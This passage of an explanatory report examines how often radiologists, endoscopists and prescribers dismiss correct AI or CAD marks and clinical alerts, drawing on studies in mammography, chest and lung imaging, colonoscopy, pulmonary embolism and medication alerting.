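False marks also do not seem to make readers ignore the software in general, since Alberdi's British readers recalled more healthy women when it marked them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a member of Alberdi's audience suggested adjusting the software to each reader's skill. The threshold rule supports this suggestion, because a reader who can reliably reject false marks loses less by seeing more of them.

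In the French experiment, the AI made a great many false marks, yet second readers dismissed only about 8% of its correct ones. This is probably because cancer was common in the set and screening radiologists had already found all of these cancers. The second readers also left many of the false marks uncorrected. Sossavi and colleagues report that the readers corrected 63% of the AI's errors on benign macrocalcifications (larger calcium deposits), 46% on benign microcalcifications and just 21% on benign masses.

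### Why do dismissals persist with AI?

Some AI systems have cut false marks by more than 90%, yet the panels in the NHS arbitration study dismissed 60% to 84% of the AI's correct marks on later cancers. The Chicago radiologists dismissed 71% of the correct CAD marks on cancers they had overlooked. On the face of it, removing most of the false marks made no difference to how often readers dismissed correct ones.

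But readers in the two experiments faced similar ratios of false marks to useful ones. The Chicago set contained unusually many cancers, so each radiologist saw about 600 false marks and 13 correct marks on cancers they had overlooked, or 46 to 1. In the NHS study, which had a realistic share of cancers, the AI drew boxes for about 3,140 cancer-free women and correctly marked about 57 later cancers, or 55 to 1. Comparing the two dismissal rates is therefore a poor test of whether fewer false marks lead to fewer dismissals.

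At those ratios, and with the same 3% figure, the formula gives these ideal dismissal rates:

| Experiment | Ideal rate, 88% skill | Ideal rate, 68% skill | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 27% | 58% | 71% |
| NHS arbitration | 30% | 68% | 60% to 84% |

The Chicago radiologists dismissed more correct marks than the rule would justify at either level of skill. They may have kept using their clinical threshold on a set of cases where cancer was much more common, or the cancers may have been even harder to recognise than those identified in hindsight. The range observed for the NHS panels includes the ideal dismissal rate for cancers with faint signs.

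The panels did not behave quite like the ideal reader, however. They upheld about a quarter of the AI's recalls whether or not the woman went on to have cancer, and for healthy women that is about twice the share the formula allows. Since the panels could hardly tell the two groups apart, accepting more boxes would have recovered some cancers but increased needless recalls in the same proportion.

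This also explains why reducing false marks should help more with some cancers than with others. Cutting false marks from 2,800 to 100 lowers the ideal dismissal rate from 97% to 44% for a cancer that the reader can usually recognise, but only from almost 100% to 92% for one with faint signs. Most of the AI's correct marks on cancers diagnosed later are on faint signs, since human readers had already passed those mammograms as normal.

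PRAIM, in Germany, provides the best hint from live screening that radiologists accept marks more readily when marks are rarer. Its safety net flagged few mammograms, and its alerts led to recall far more often than the AI flags in Sweden, Hungary and Scotland did. But the alerts also led to a cancer diagnosis about ten times as often, so radiologists had good reason to accept more of them regardless of their past experience with false marks. The safety net's high threshold would also have excluded many of the faint cancers whose marks readers are most likely to dismiss.

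## Are correct marks dismissed in other imaging, from lung scans to colonoscopy?

In breast screening, a correct mark is easy to dismiss because cancer is rare, the cancers that readers overlook are mostly faint, and nobody can confirm a mark without calling the woman back. Other kinds of imaging differ on one or more of these points.

### Lung cancer on chest X-rays

*Advances in digital chest radiography* (De Boo, 2012), a doctoral thesis, includes the experiment most similar to those in mammography, led by Bartjan de Hoop. His team used chest X-rays of 111 people from a Dutch-Belgian lung-screening trial. CT scans had revealed 49 cancers in 46 of them, and the team included only cancers that were visible on the X-ray once someone knew where to look. Two radiologists and four radiology residents read each X-ray unaided and then with CAD, which marked 30 of the 49 cancers and made 2.4 false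 marks per X-ray.

On 59 occasions, CAD marked a cancer that one of the six readers had overlooked. The readers rejected 47 of these marks (80%), compared with 71% in Chicago. The radiologists rejected 11 of 12 and the residents 36 of 47. The radiologists had overlooked fewer of the marked cancers, so the ones they missed were probably harder.

Readers could record a finding at any of four confidence levels, and the researchers counted even the lowest, a "very low degree of suspicion", as a detection. So in 47 cases a reader saw a mark on a cancer and did not consider the spot even slightly suspicious.

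The readers had some ability to tell correct marks from false ones, though. They accepted 12 of the 59 correct marks (20%) but only 54 of about 1,600 false ones (3%). In the bell-curve model from the previous section, that corresponds to about a 76% chance of finding a marked cancer more suspicious than a false mark. With 27 false marks for each correct one, an ideal reader with that skill would reject only about a quarter of the correct marks if a further test is worthwhile at a 3% chance of cancer. Like the Chicago radiologists, these readers seem to have been much stricter than was warranted in a set with so many cancers.

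They also withdrew 117 of their own findings because CAD had not marked the spot. Eleven of these were cancers, which almost cancelled out the 12 cancers they gained.

Both radiologists found one cancer in the set without CAD, but none of the four residents marked it even after a CAD prompt. Its signs were visible to experienced readers, so the residents seem to have failed to recognize them.

### Feedback did not help

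De Boo and several of the same researchers suspected that readers rejected correct marks because they did not know the software well enough to trust it. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012), five residents and one radiologist read 140 chest X-rays, 56 of which showed a single nodule (a small round spot that may or may not be cancer). After every 35 X-rays, a researcher went through the cases with the reader and showed which marks had been right.

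The readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks (17%), 16 in each half of the experiment. As a share of all correct marks, de Hoop's readers dismissed 47 of 180 (26%), not 80%.

De Boo and colleagues also graded how easy each nodule was to see. The numbers of marks in the table below are calculated from the share of nodules in each grade that CAD marked.

| Visibility of nodule | Correct marks shown | Dismissed | Dismissal rate |
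|---|---|---|---|
| High | 102 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 42 | 7 | 17% |
| Low or very low | about 48 | 25 | about 52% |
| All | 192 | 32 | 17% |

(The published shares for the low grade don't quite add up, so the third row is approximate.)

Readers never rejected marks on obvious nodules but rejected about half of the marks on faint ones. In CADET II, readers also rejected marks on subtle cancers more often than marks on other cancers.

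The feedback result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop dismissal by showing readers their mistakes, as Warren's team suggested for mammography panels. But the training covered only 140 cases, and readers may need far more. De Boo and colleagues point out that one day of training had raised readers' sensitivity with CAD in bowel CT, but also somewhat increased false alarms, whereas the training that helped in mammography took four weeks. They suggest that readers learn to use marks on well-defined lesions faster than marks on lesions that blend into the background.

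AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* (2012) describes a Dutch study in which a second radiologist improved nodule detection more than CAD did. Twelve radiologists read 300 chest X-rays, and their average sensitivity was 64% alone, 67.8% with CAD and 73.1% when two readers' results were combined. The combined results presumably counted whatever either reader had found, so neither could dismiss the other's findings. This may explain part of the difference.

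Current AI makes far fewer false marks on chest X-rays than the systems in the two CAD experiments did. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) found between 0.065 and 0.147 false marks per examination for three AI systems, compared with 1.9 and 2.4 in those experiments. The AI systems also found fewer nodules as visibility decreased, with the sharpest drop at the faintest grade. A lower dismissal rate with these systems would be hard to interpret, because they may seldom mark the nodules where readers are most likely to reject a correct mark. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these systems' correct marks readers dismiss.

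### Nodules on CT scans

A CT scan shows the lungs slice by slice, so ribs and blood vessels do not lie on top of a nodule as they do on an X-ray, but false marks are still very common. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026) reports 5.28 and 7.97 false marks per scan for two commercial AI systems, and 1.61 and 3.56 for two radiologists. Even the lower AI figure is about twice the number of false marks that the older CAD put on a mammogram examination.

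In lung CT, a "correct" mark usually means a mark on a nodule, and most nodules are harmless. In *Effect of emphysema on AI software and human reader performance* (2024), a panel reviewed findings that only an AI or only a human reader had made. Of the AI's 87, 49 were real nodules (56%). In mammography, only about 1 in 100 flags that the AI alone raises leads to a cancer. However, 96 of the 118 real nodules that only one of the two had found were lymph nodes or nodules of a kind that is usually benign. A radiologist who rejected marks on those would have dismissed correct marks at little or no cost to the patient. (The human reader had not seen the AI's marks, so none of these findings counts as a dismissal.)

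Radiologists act on many AI marks in lung CT. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (2024), a systematic review, found that trained radiologists reading with AI had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than those reading without it. For nodules that needed follow-up, sensitivity rose by 5 to 13 percentage points and specificity fell by 3 to 6. For nodules of any size, sensitivity rose by 16 to 56 points.

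There is also evidence that radiologists do not act on many marks. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024) simulated the use of an AI in 140 assessments. The radiologist and the AI had found exactly the same nodules in 26 of them and disagreed to some extent in the other 114. The radiologists changed their number of nodules in only 27 assessments, so they kept their original number in at least three-quarters of the disagreements. Some of the AI's extra findings must have been wrong, but the count does not show how many.

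*The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes* (2022) tested two radiographers who read screening scans with software. They identified 68.0% and 73.7% of the positive scans, compared with 91.1% for the study's radiologists. These figures do not separate nodules that the software failed to mark from any that it marked and the radiographer rejected, and the large American comparisons of mammography CAD have the same limitation. There does not seem to be a dismissal rate for lung CT comparable to the 71% from Chicago.

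### Polyps on CT and in live colonoscopy

CT colonography is a CT scan of the bowel used to look for polyps, growths on the bowel wall that may turn into cancer. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (2015) tested 10 inexperienced and 16 experienced readers with and without CAD marks. With the marks, the inexperienced readers' sensitivity for patients with polyps rose from 39.1% to 53.2%. The experienced readers' sensitivity rose from 57.5% to 62.1%, a gain that chance could explain. The larger benefit to beginners resembles the results in mammography and chest X-rays. Even with the marks, both groups missed more than a third of the patients with polyps, but it is unclear how many of the missed polyps CAD had correctly marked.

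In a colonoscopy, the doctor (an endoscopist) moves a camera through the bowel and watches the video. The AI draws a box when it detects a possible polyp. If the endoscopist isn't sure, they can move the camera closer or rinse the spot, and then remove the polyp for testing. Accepting a false mark takes some time and sometimes leads to an unnecessary removal.

The best evidence on missed polyps comes from tandem trials, in which endoscopists examine each patient twice in succession and count polyps found only the second time as missed by the first examination. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026), a review, gives miss rates for adenomas (the kind of polyp that can become cancer) of 13.9% with AI and 40.0% without.

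These figures set an upper limit on the share of correct flags that the endoscopists dismissed. Suppose that, of 100 adenomas, an endoscopist misses 40 without AI and 14 with it. Even if the AI had flagged all 14 and the endoscopist had rejected every flag, the endoscopist would have dismissed flags on only 14 of the 40 adenomas they would have missed without AI, or 35%. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) pooled 28 randomised trials and found that AI cut missed adenomas by 55%, which gives a limit of 45% by the same calculation. Both limits are well below the 80% in de Hoop's experiment.

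These ceilings may be too low, though. An endoscopist who rejects a correct flag because the spot looks normal may judge it normal again on the second examination, and the lesion is then not counted as missed.

Endoscopists can also miss polyps that were never flagged. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Lower Adenoma Miss Rate of Computer-Aided Detection-Assisted Colonoscopy vs Routine White-Light Colonoscopy*, distinguish polyps that appear on the screen but go unrecognised from those the camera never shows. MDedge reported an American tandem trial in which the AI detected 285 polyps and failed to flag only three that the endoscopists saw. The researchers inferred that folds in the bowel had probably hidden the polyps missed during AI-assisted colonoscopy. That is plausible, but the two numbers don't establish it, because endoscopists could also have missed polyps by rejecting correct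 flags.

Rejections of correct flags are hard to count in colonoscopy because of how researchers define a false positive. According to *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (2021), one occurs when the algorithm identifies a polyp "that the endoscopist would disagree with". *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* (2026) similarly describes the usual definition as a flagged area that the endoscopist inspects and finds not to be a polyp. Under such definitions, a correct flag that the endoscopist rejects counts as a false positive, so the measured dismissal rate would be zero however many flagged polyps the endoscopist missed. Researchers could avoid this by saving the video and having other experts review the rejected flags.

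An experiment with recorded video came closer to measuring the response to each box. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 doctors and nurses watched 29 clips, 17 of which showed a polyp, once with an AI's boxes and once without. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way, so they could have dismissed very few correct boxes. The boxes did not make them much faster either. The AI took a median of 1.16 seconds to detect a polyp, while the participants took 2.90 seconds with the boxes and 2.97 without. Troya and colleagues suggest that checking every box may have used up the time saved.

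The boxes did make the participants more willing to call something a polyp: participants mistook normal bowel for a polyp in a median of six clips with the boxes and four without. They looked at false boxes for less than half of the time the boxes were on screen, and for only a quarter of the time when the boxes lasted less than a second.

Endoscopists in live trials also tend to accept AI prompts. In the meta-analysis of 28 trials, those using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless, and took nine seconds longer per examination. But *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (2024), which randomised about 500 patients, found no benefit. Endoscopists found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without. They may have rejected correct flags, or the AI may have flagged little that they had not already seen. The gastroenterologist Aasma Shaukat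 told MDedge that researchers often don't know what endoscopists believed about the tool while using it.

### Blood clots in the lungs

The largest record of radiologists accepting and rejecting AI flags in clinical practice concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Without treatment, more than 30% of patients die. Doctors who suspect an embolism order a CT scan with a dye that turns the blood vessels white, so that a clot appears as a dark gap.

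Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied eight sites of an American academic health system that introduced an AI for these scans between August 2019 and July 2022. Their data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and include the AI's result for 53,880 of the scans. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an alert with the suspicious slice and a heat map.

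The AI flagged 10.7% of scans. When it found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. They rejected 15.9% of its flags on average, but the rate fell from about 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second. The researchers' two main explanations for the fall are that radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or that they may have developed automation bias and accepted flags without checking them properly. Pressure from the hospital to avoid missed diagnoses could also have contributed.

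If radiologists had simply begun to accept flags they used to reject, a fall of 18 percentage points on 10.7% of scans would add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The researchers saw no discernible change in the share of scans that radiologists read as positive, but that share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a two-point rise. If there was no rise, the flags themselves may have improved, although the researchers say the software's core functions stayed the same.

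Five years after the AI arrived, the 5% of radiologists who disagreed with it most were rejecting about half of its flags or more, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. Some of this spread is probably chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, which produced about seven AI flags a year. If every radiologist with that volume had a true rejection rate of 12%, about 1 in 25 would still reject at least three of the seven flags (43%) in a given year.

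The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse over the AI's image before signing the report. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of the alerts accepted 91% of the flags. Acceptance was about 81% both for those who did so for 8% of the alerts and for those who did so for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the AI, while the most engaged examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. The most engaged radiologists may instead have looked at the image because they already doubted the flag.

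### What follow-up scans say about the rejected flags

No independent expert checked whether the flags that radiologists rejected were correct. The researchers looked instead at patients who had another scan within 30 days, who made up 1,375 (3.8%) of the 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had read. They sorted each scan by whether both the radiologist and the AI found a clot, only the radiologist did, only the AI did, or neither did.

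Among patients who returned for a second scan after the radiologist had rejected the AI's first flag, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot in 30.8%, and neither did in 65.4%. No second scan was flagged by the AI alone. These percentages and the published test statistics are consistent with a group of 26 patients, including eight in whom both found a clot, 17 in whom neither did, and one in whom only the radiologist did. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval around 30.8% runs from about 17% to 50%.

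Eight of the 25 patients had a clot on the later scan, but this does not prove that the first flags were right. Clots form quickly, often in the legs, and travel to the lungs, so someone ill enough to need two scans in a month could easily develop a new clot between them. A breast cancer diagnosed a year after a dismissed mark has usually been growing in the same place, whereas a clot seen three weeks later may not have existed at the time of the first scan. The researchers also compared whole scans and not locations, so the AI could have flagged a harmless smudge in one lung before a real clot appeared in the other.

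The second reading was not independent either, because the radiologist who read the second scan also had the AI's alert. Agreement between the radiologist and the AI on a positive scan is therefore weaker evidence than a positive reading from an expert who had not seen the alert.

A negative second scan is equally weak evidence that the AI was wrong, because clots can dissolve. Among returning patients for whom the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second scan in only 36.1%. Most of the others had presumably been treated. Patients whose AI flag the radiologist rejected would not normally have been treated, but small clots can clear without treatment.

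The follow-up data suggest that some rejected flags may have been right. When neither the radiologist nor the AI had found a clot on the first scan, 87.1% of returning patients had the same result again, so at most 12.9% had a clot found by both. The rate after a rejected flag was more than twice that, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 70. Either the AI had detected some real clots, or its flags picked out patients who were more likely to develop one.

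About 95% of the patients with a rejected flag had no second scan within 30 days, and those who did were probably the ones whose symptoms had persisted or got worse, so the 30.8% can't be applied to all the rejected flags. If it could, radiologists would have dismissed about 6% of the AI's correct flags. If every rejected flag had been correct, they would have dismissed 16%. Both percentages are of all correct flags, including those for clots the radiologist would have found without the AI. The dismissal rate for clots the radiologist had overlooked could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the data.

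### Where the mammography pattern recurs

| Field | How common the target is | How a reader can check a mark | Cost of a needless follow-up | Correct marks dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | about 1 woman in 100 | recall on another day | more tests for a healthy woman | 71% of those on overlooked cancers (Chicago) |
| Chest X-ray | about 40% of the experimental sets | usually a CT scan | a CT scan | 80% of those on overlooked cancers; 17% and 26% of all |
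| Lung CT | nodules common, cancers rare | other slices, or a later scan | often another scan | no count |
| CT colonography | varies with the patients | other slices, or a colonoscopy | a colonoscopy | no count |
| Live colonoscopy | adenomas in about 38% of patients | at once, with the camera | seconds, or removal of a harmless polyp | at most about 35% to 45% of those on overlooked adenomas |
| Pulmonary embolism | about 10% of scans | other slices of the same scan | blood thinners, with a risk of bleeding | at most 16% of all |

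Dismissal of correct marks recurs most clearly on chest X-rays, where readers rejected most correct marks on cancers they had overlooked, and the rejected marks were concentrated on faint lesions. The rarity of disease can't fully explain this, because about 40% of the X-rays had cancers or nodules. Most readers in both experiments were residents with at most a few years of practice, so they were less likely than experienced readers to have applied the strict standards of a clinic.

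Colonoscopy departs from the pattern as the threshold rule predicts. Polyps are common and a mistaken acceptance has minor consequences, so endoscopists should accept weaker evidence, rejecting fewer correct flags and removing more harmless polyps. The trials are consistent with both predictions. Being able to check a flag at once probably also helps, but no one has separated its effect from those of prevalence and the consequences of a mistaken acceptance. One way to do so would be to show the same flagged polyps to endoscopists who can move the camera and to others who can only watch.

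A missed pulmonary embolism can kill within days, which gives radiologists a reason to accept flags. But the low rejection rate doesn't prove that they accept correct flags more readily than mammogram readers do, because the rate in CADET II, calculated on the same basis, was only 9%.

The two fields with the highest measured dismissal rates, mammography and chest X-rays, both use flat images. In CT and colonoscopy, the reader can check a marked spot in another slice or from another angle, which may settle some doubts. However, recognition errors persisted in breast tomosynthesis, which also provides slices.

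## How often are accurate medication and deterioration alerts overridden?

Hospitals also use clinical decision support systems, which compare each new prescription with the patient's electronic health record and a database of rules. They show an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes another drug that interacts badly with it. Similar systems remind clinicians about overdue care or warn that a patient may be getting worse. A clinician who goes ahead despite an alert overrides it, much as a radiologist dismisses a mark.

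A radiologist looks at marks as part of reading the image, but a prescriber often gets an alert while doing something else. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, distinguish pop-up alerts, which block the order until the clinician responds, from passive alerts, which need no response. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose.

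An alert may also concern something the clinician already knows. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, prescribers saw an alert when a patient's genes slowed the breakdown of certain painkillers. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken these drugs before (845 of 1,412) and 4% of the rest (37 of 949). Someone who has taken a drug before has probably tolerated it, and the prescriber may know that.

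A correct alert can still be irrelevant to the patient. At the teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescriptions that paired two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the alerts about very severe drug interactions. Taking both at once can be dangerous, but many of these patients were probably switching from one drug to the other. The researchers attributed some false alerts to the system checking for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period.

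A biopsy can show whether a mark on a mammogram was right, but drug alerts rarely have such a test, because an alert applies a general rule and someone has to judge whether the rule matters for this patient. Researchers therefore ask pharmacists or doctors to review the patient's record afterwards. An override is appropriate if the reviewers think the clinician had good reason to go ahead, and inappropriate if they think the clinician should have acted on the alert. The override rate is the share of alerts shown that clinicians overrode, whether appropriately or not.

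Studies usually report inappropriate overrides as a share of the overrides reviewed. The measure comparable to a dismissal rate for correct CAD marks would be the share of all relevant alerts that clinicians overrode. Calculating it also requires reviewing the records of patients whose alerts clinicians accepted, which few studies do.

### Reviews of overridden drug alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies of overridden drug alerts. In one of them, by Nanji and colleagues, prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs over three years. Reviewers judged about 60% of all the overrides they examined appropriate, but the share depended heavily on the type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate drugs, 96.5% for allergies, 62%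 for interactions and only 2.2% for suggested changes in patients with poor kidney function. (Poly and colleagues list the study's overall override rate as 46.2%, which looks like a slip, since their own rates for the first three types run from 52% to 82%.)

In another study in the review, by Wong and colleagues, clinicians in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital overrode 88.5% of 24,231 drug alerts in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists examined 2,448 of the overrides and judged 18.4% inappropriate.

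Wong's team also found that the patient received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and that 56 of these led to a possible or definite injury from it. The injury rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.74 after appropriate ones. The people who assessed the injuries did not know how the pharmacists had judged each override.

The sixfold difference is less alarming given the details of the 56 cases. In 52 of them, the reviewers thought that something other than the drug could have been the cause. At least 36 were a prolonged QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but is not itself an injury the patient would notice. One patient with a prolonged QT interval on admission had a cardiac arrest after an override and died a few days later, and the reviewers considered a link possible. The two rates are consistent with 56 cases only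 if about 80 of the 1,636 overrides were inappropriate, which would mean that about three-quarters of the injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved.

Reviewers can reasonably approve an override even when the patient suffers the harm the alert warned of, because prescribers often accept a known risk when treating a sick patient.

The label "inappropriate" may not be reliable, because reviewers' judgments of overridden drug-interaction alerts varied widely between studies. Pharmacists in the Boston units judged 82% of these overrides appropriate, while reviewers in another intensive-care study in the same review judged none appropriate. In a study of outpatient practices from 2009 to 2011, also in the review, reviewers judged 12% appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered primary care in the same three years, reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate, even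 though they sampled overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often.

Clinicians may differ that much, but the reviewers' criteria and the choice of alerts probably account for much of the gap. Poly and colleagues report excellent agreement between reviewers within the same study, but those reviewers had written their criteria together, so separate research teams might still disagree.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, pooled 44 more recent studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of alerts (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too widely for an average to mean much. Only five of the studies assessed patient outcomes.

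Alerts may still help despite high override rates. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broad review of safety measures, found moderate evidence that systems of this type reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs.

### One hundred alerts in Seoul

Park and colleagues reviewed accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. They studied the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center, where passive alerts appear before the physician confirms an order. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the records behind 382 alerts, all of 20 types that physicians often overrode, and judged that 28 of them were relevant to the patient. For every 100 alerts, rounded to whole numbers, the results were:

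| Was the alert relevant? | What the physician did | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | changed the order | 3 |
| Yes | overrode the alert | 4 |
| No | overrode the alert | 89 |
| No | changed the order needlessly | 2 |
| No | reviewers could not judge the response | 2 |

The physicians overrode 93 of the 100 alerts, and only 4 of those overrides (4%) were wrong. But only 7 alerts were relevant, and the physicians overrode 4 of them. In the full sample, they overrode 15 of 28 relevant alerts (54%). With so few relevant alerts, the true rate could be from about 36% to 70%.

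A physician who overrode every alert without reading it would have been wrong 7 times in 100, which doesn't look much worse than 4 in 93. The share of overrides that are wrong is therefore a poor test of whether physicians are paying attention.

The Seoul physicians evidently paid some attention, because they changed the order after 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones.

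These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Before discussion, the reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on whether the physician had responded correctly (0.28). If they were wrong about even a few of the 28 relevant alerts, the 54% would change noticeably. The sample also left out interaction alerts.

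The study also found that the usual way of counting overrides, from computer logs, misses many of them. The log had classed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted. In at least 155 of those cases (85%), the records showed that the patient got the same prescription within 48 hours anyway, so the reviewers counted an override. An earlier study at the hospital had relied on the log alone and put the override rate at 61.9%. Hospitals that count from logs may therefore greatly overestimate how many alerts clinicians accept.

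### High override rates with few mistakes, and the reverse

For studies that reviewed only overridden alerts, it is still possible to calculate a minimum for the share of relevant alerts that clinicians overrode. The calculation generously assumes that every accepted alert was relevant:

minimum share = inappropriate overrides ÷ (inappropriate overrides + accepted alerts)

The table applies this to several kinds of alert. The first row is from the teaching hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, the second from Seoul, and the rest from two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed.

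| Alerts | Overridden, per 100 alerts | Overrides judged inappropriate | Inappropriate overrides, per 100 alerts | Minimum share of relevant alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe interactions, teaching hospital | 88 | 3% | 3 | 19% |
| Emergency department, Seoul | 93 | 4% | 4 | 36% (54% by direct count) |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 97 | 13% | 12 | 81% |
| Interactions, intensive care | 92 | 18% | 17 | 67% |
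| Dose, intensive care | 97 | 56% | 54 | 94% |
| Interactions, outpatients | 60 | 88% | 53 | 57% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients, intensive care | 2 | 86% | 2 | 2% |

The figures in the last two columns are reliable only if the overrides reviewed were typical of all overrides of that kind. This is doubtful for intensive care, where the pharmacists chose particular alerts to study and reviewed only 41 dose overrides and 21 overrides for older patients.

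In the first row, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts and were seldom wrong to do so. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those. Even a 100% override rate can be close to ideal when the alerts are inappropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides* (2021), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a year of kidney-function alerts at one hospital. Prescribers overrode every alert, and reviewers judged nearly all of the alerts inappropriate.

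By contrast, clinicians overrode only 2% of the alerts for older patients, but those overrides were usually wrong. The outpatient interaction alerts are a more serious case. Their override rate was the second lowest in the table, yet more than half of the alerts ended in an inappropriate override. The threshold rule for false marks implies that clinicians should override most alerts if most are irrelevant, so the override rate depends at least as much on how relevant the alerts are as on the clinicians.

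At the teaching hospital, prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations on orders where a prescriber had already overridden an alert about the same interaction. This suggests that most of these inappropriate overrides were not firm decisions, and that a more useful message could have prevented them. It does not clearly show that prescribers discount software, because the pharmacists had reviewed the case and could suggest something specific.

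### Do clinicians tire of alerts?

Researchers often blame alert fatigue for high override rates. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a working definition of alert fatigue in just one of 22 systematic reviews. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians might have too much information to pick out the useful alerts, or they might grow used to an alert and stop responding. The data came from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013, and included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

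Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit (confidence interval 18% to 40%). They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year (5% to 14%). A quarter of clinicians had repeat shares below 16.5%, and a quarter had shares above 35.1%. Going from the lower share to the higher would cut acceptance by about a third. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

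Drug alerts were less informative, because clinicians accepted under 1% of them and there was little room for the rate to fall.

The data did not support the idea that clinicians respond less to an alert as they grow used to it. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, and late in the season many patients would already have been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

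The study compares clinicians with one another, so it cannot show whether a clinician who received fewer reminders would accept a larger share of them. Accepting few reminders may also lead to receiving more, since a reminder about an overdue test presumably comes back until someone orders the test. When clinicians overrode a patient's first reminder, they overrode 87.9% of the later ones for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they accepted the first. Nobody reviewed whether the overrides were appropriate, so the fall in acceptance could consist entirely of justified overrides.

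One result goes against fatigue. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer, perhaps because their patients were sicker.

Among the other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite, a chart review is the most relevant to accurate alerts. Expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. In another study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital retired irrelevant alerts, but this could have happened without any change in their behavior. If the hospital had retired half of its alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding all of those, 7 acceptances per 100 alerts would become 7 per 50, which is an override rate of 86%.

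Ray and colleagues suggest that if fatigue caused the overrides, clinicians would override all types of alert at similar rates. In the Boston intensive-care units, clinicians overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of alerts for older patients, so they were not ignoring all alerts.

How hard an alert is to bypass also makes a large difference. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system stopped 96.9% of prescriptions that raised a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1% of those with only a reminder. The hospital assigned alert levels by type of problem, so these figures reflect both the force of the alert and the seriousness of the error.

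### Sepsis and deterioration warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Each hour of delayed treatment raises mortality by about 8%, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, so alert systems tend to favour catching every case over avoiding false alarms. Many of the trainee doctors surveyed for that paper found the alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found that sepsis alerts were accurate or gave them new information.

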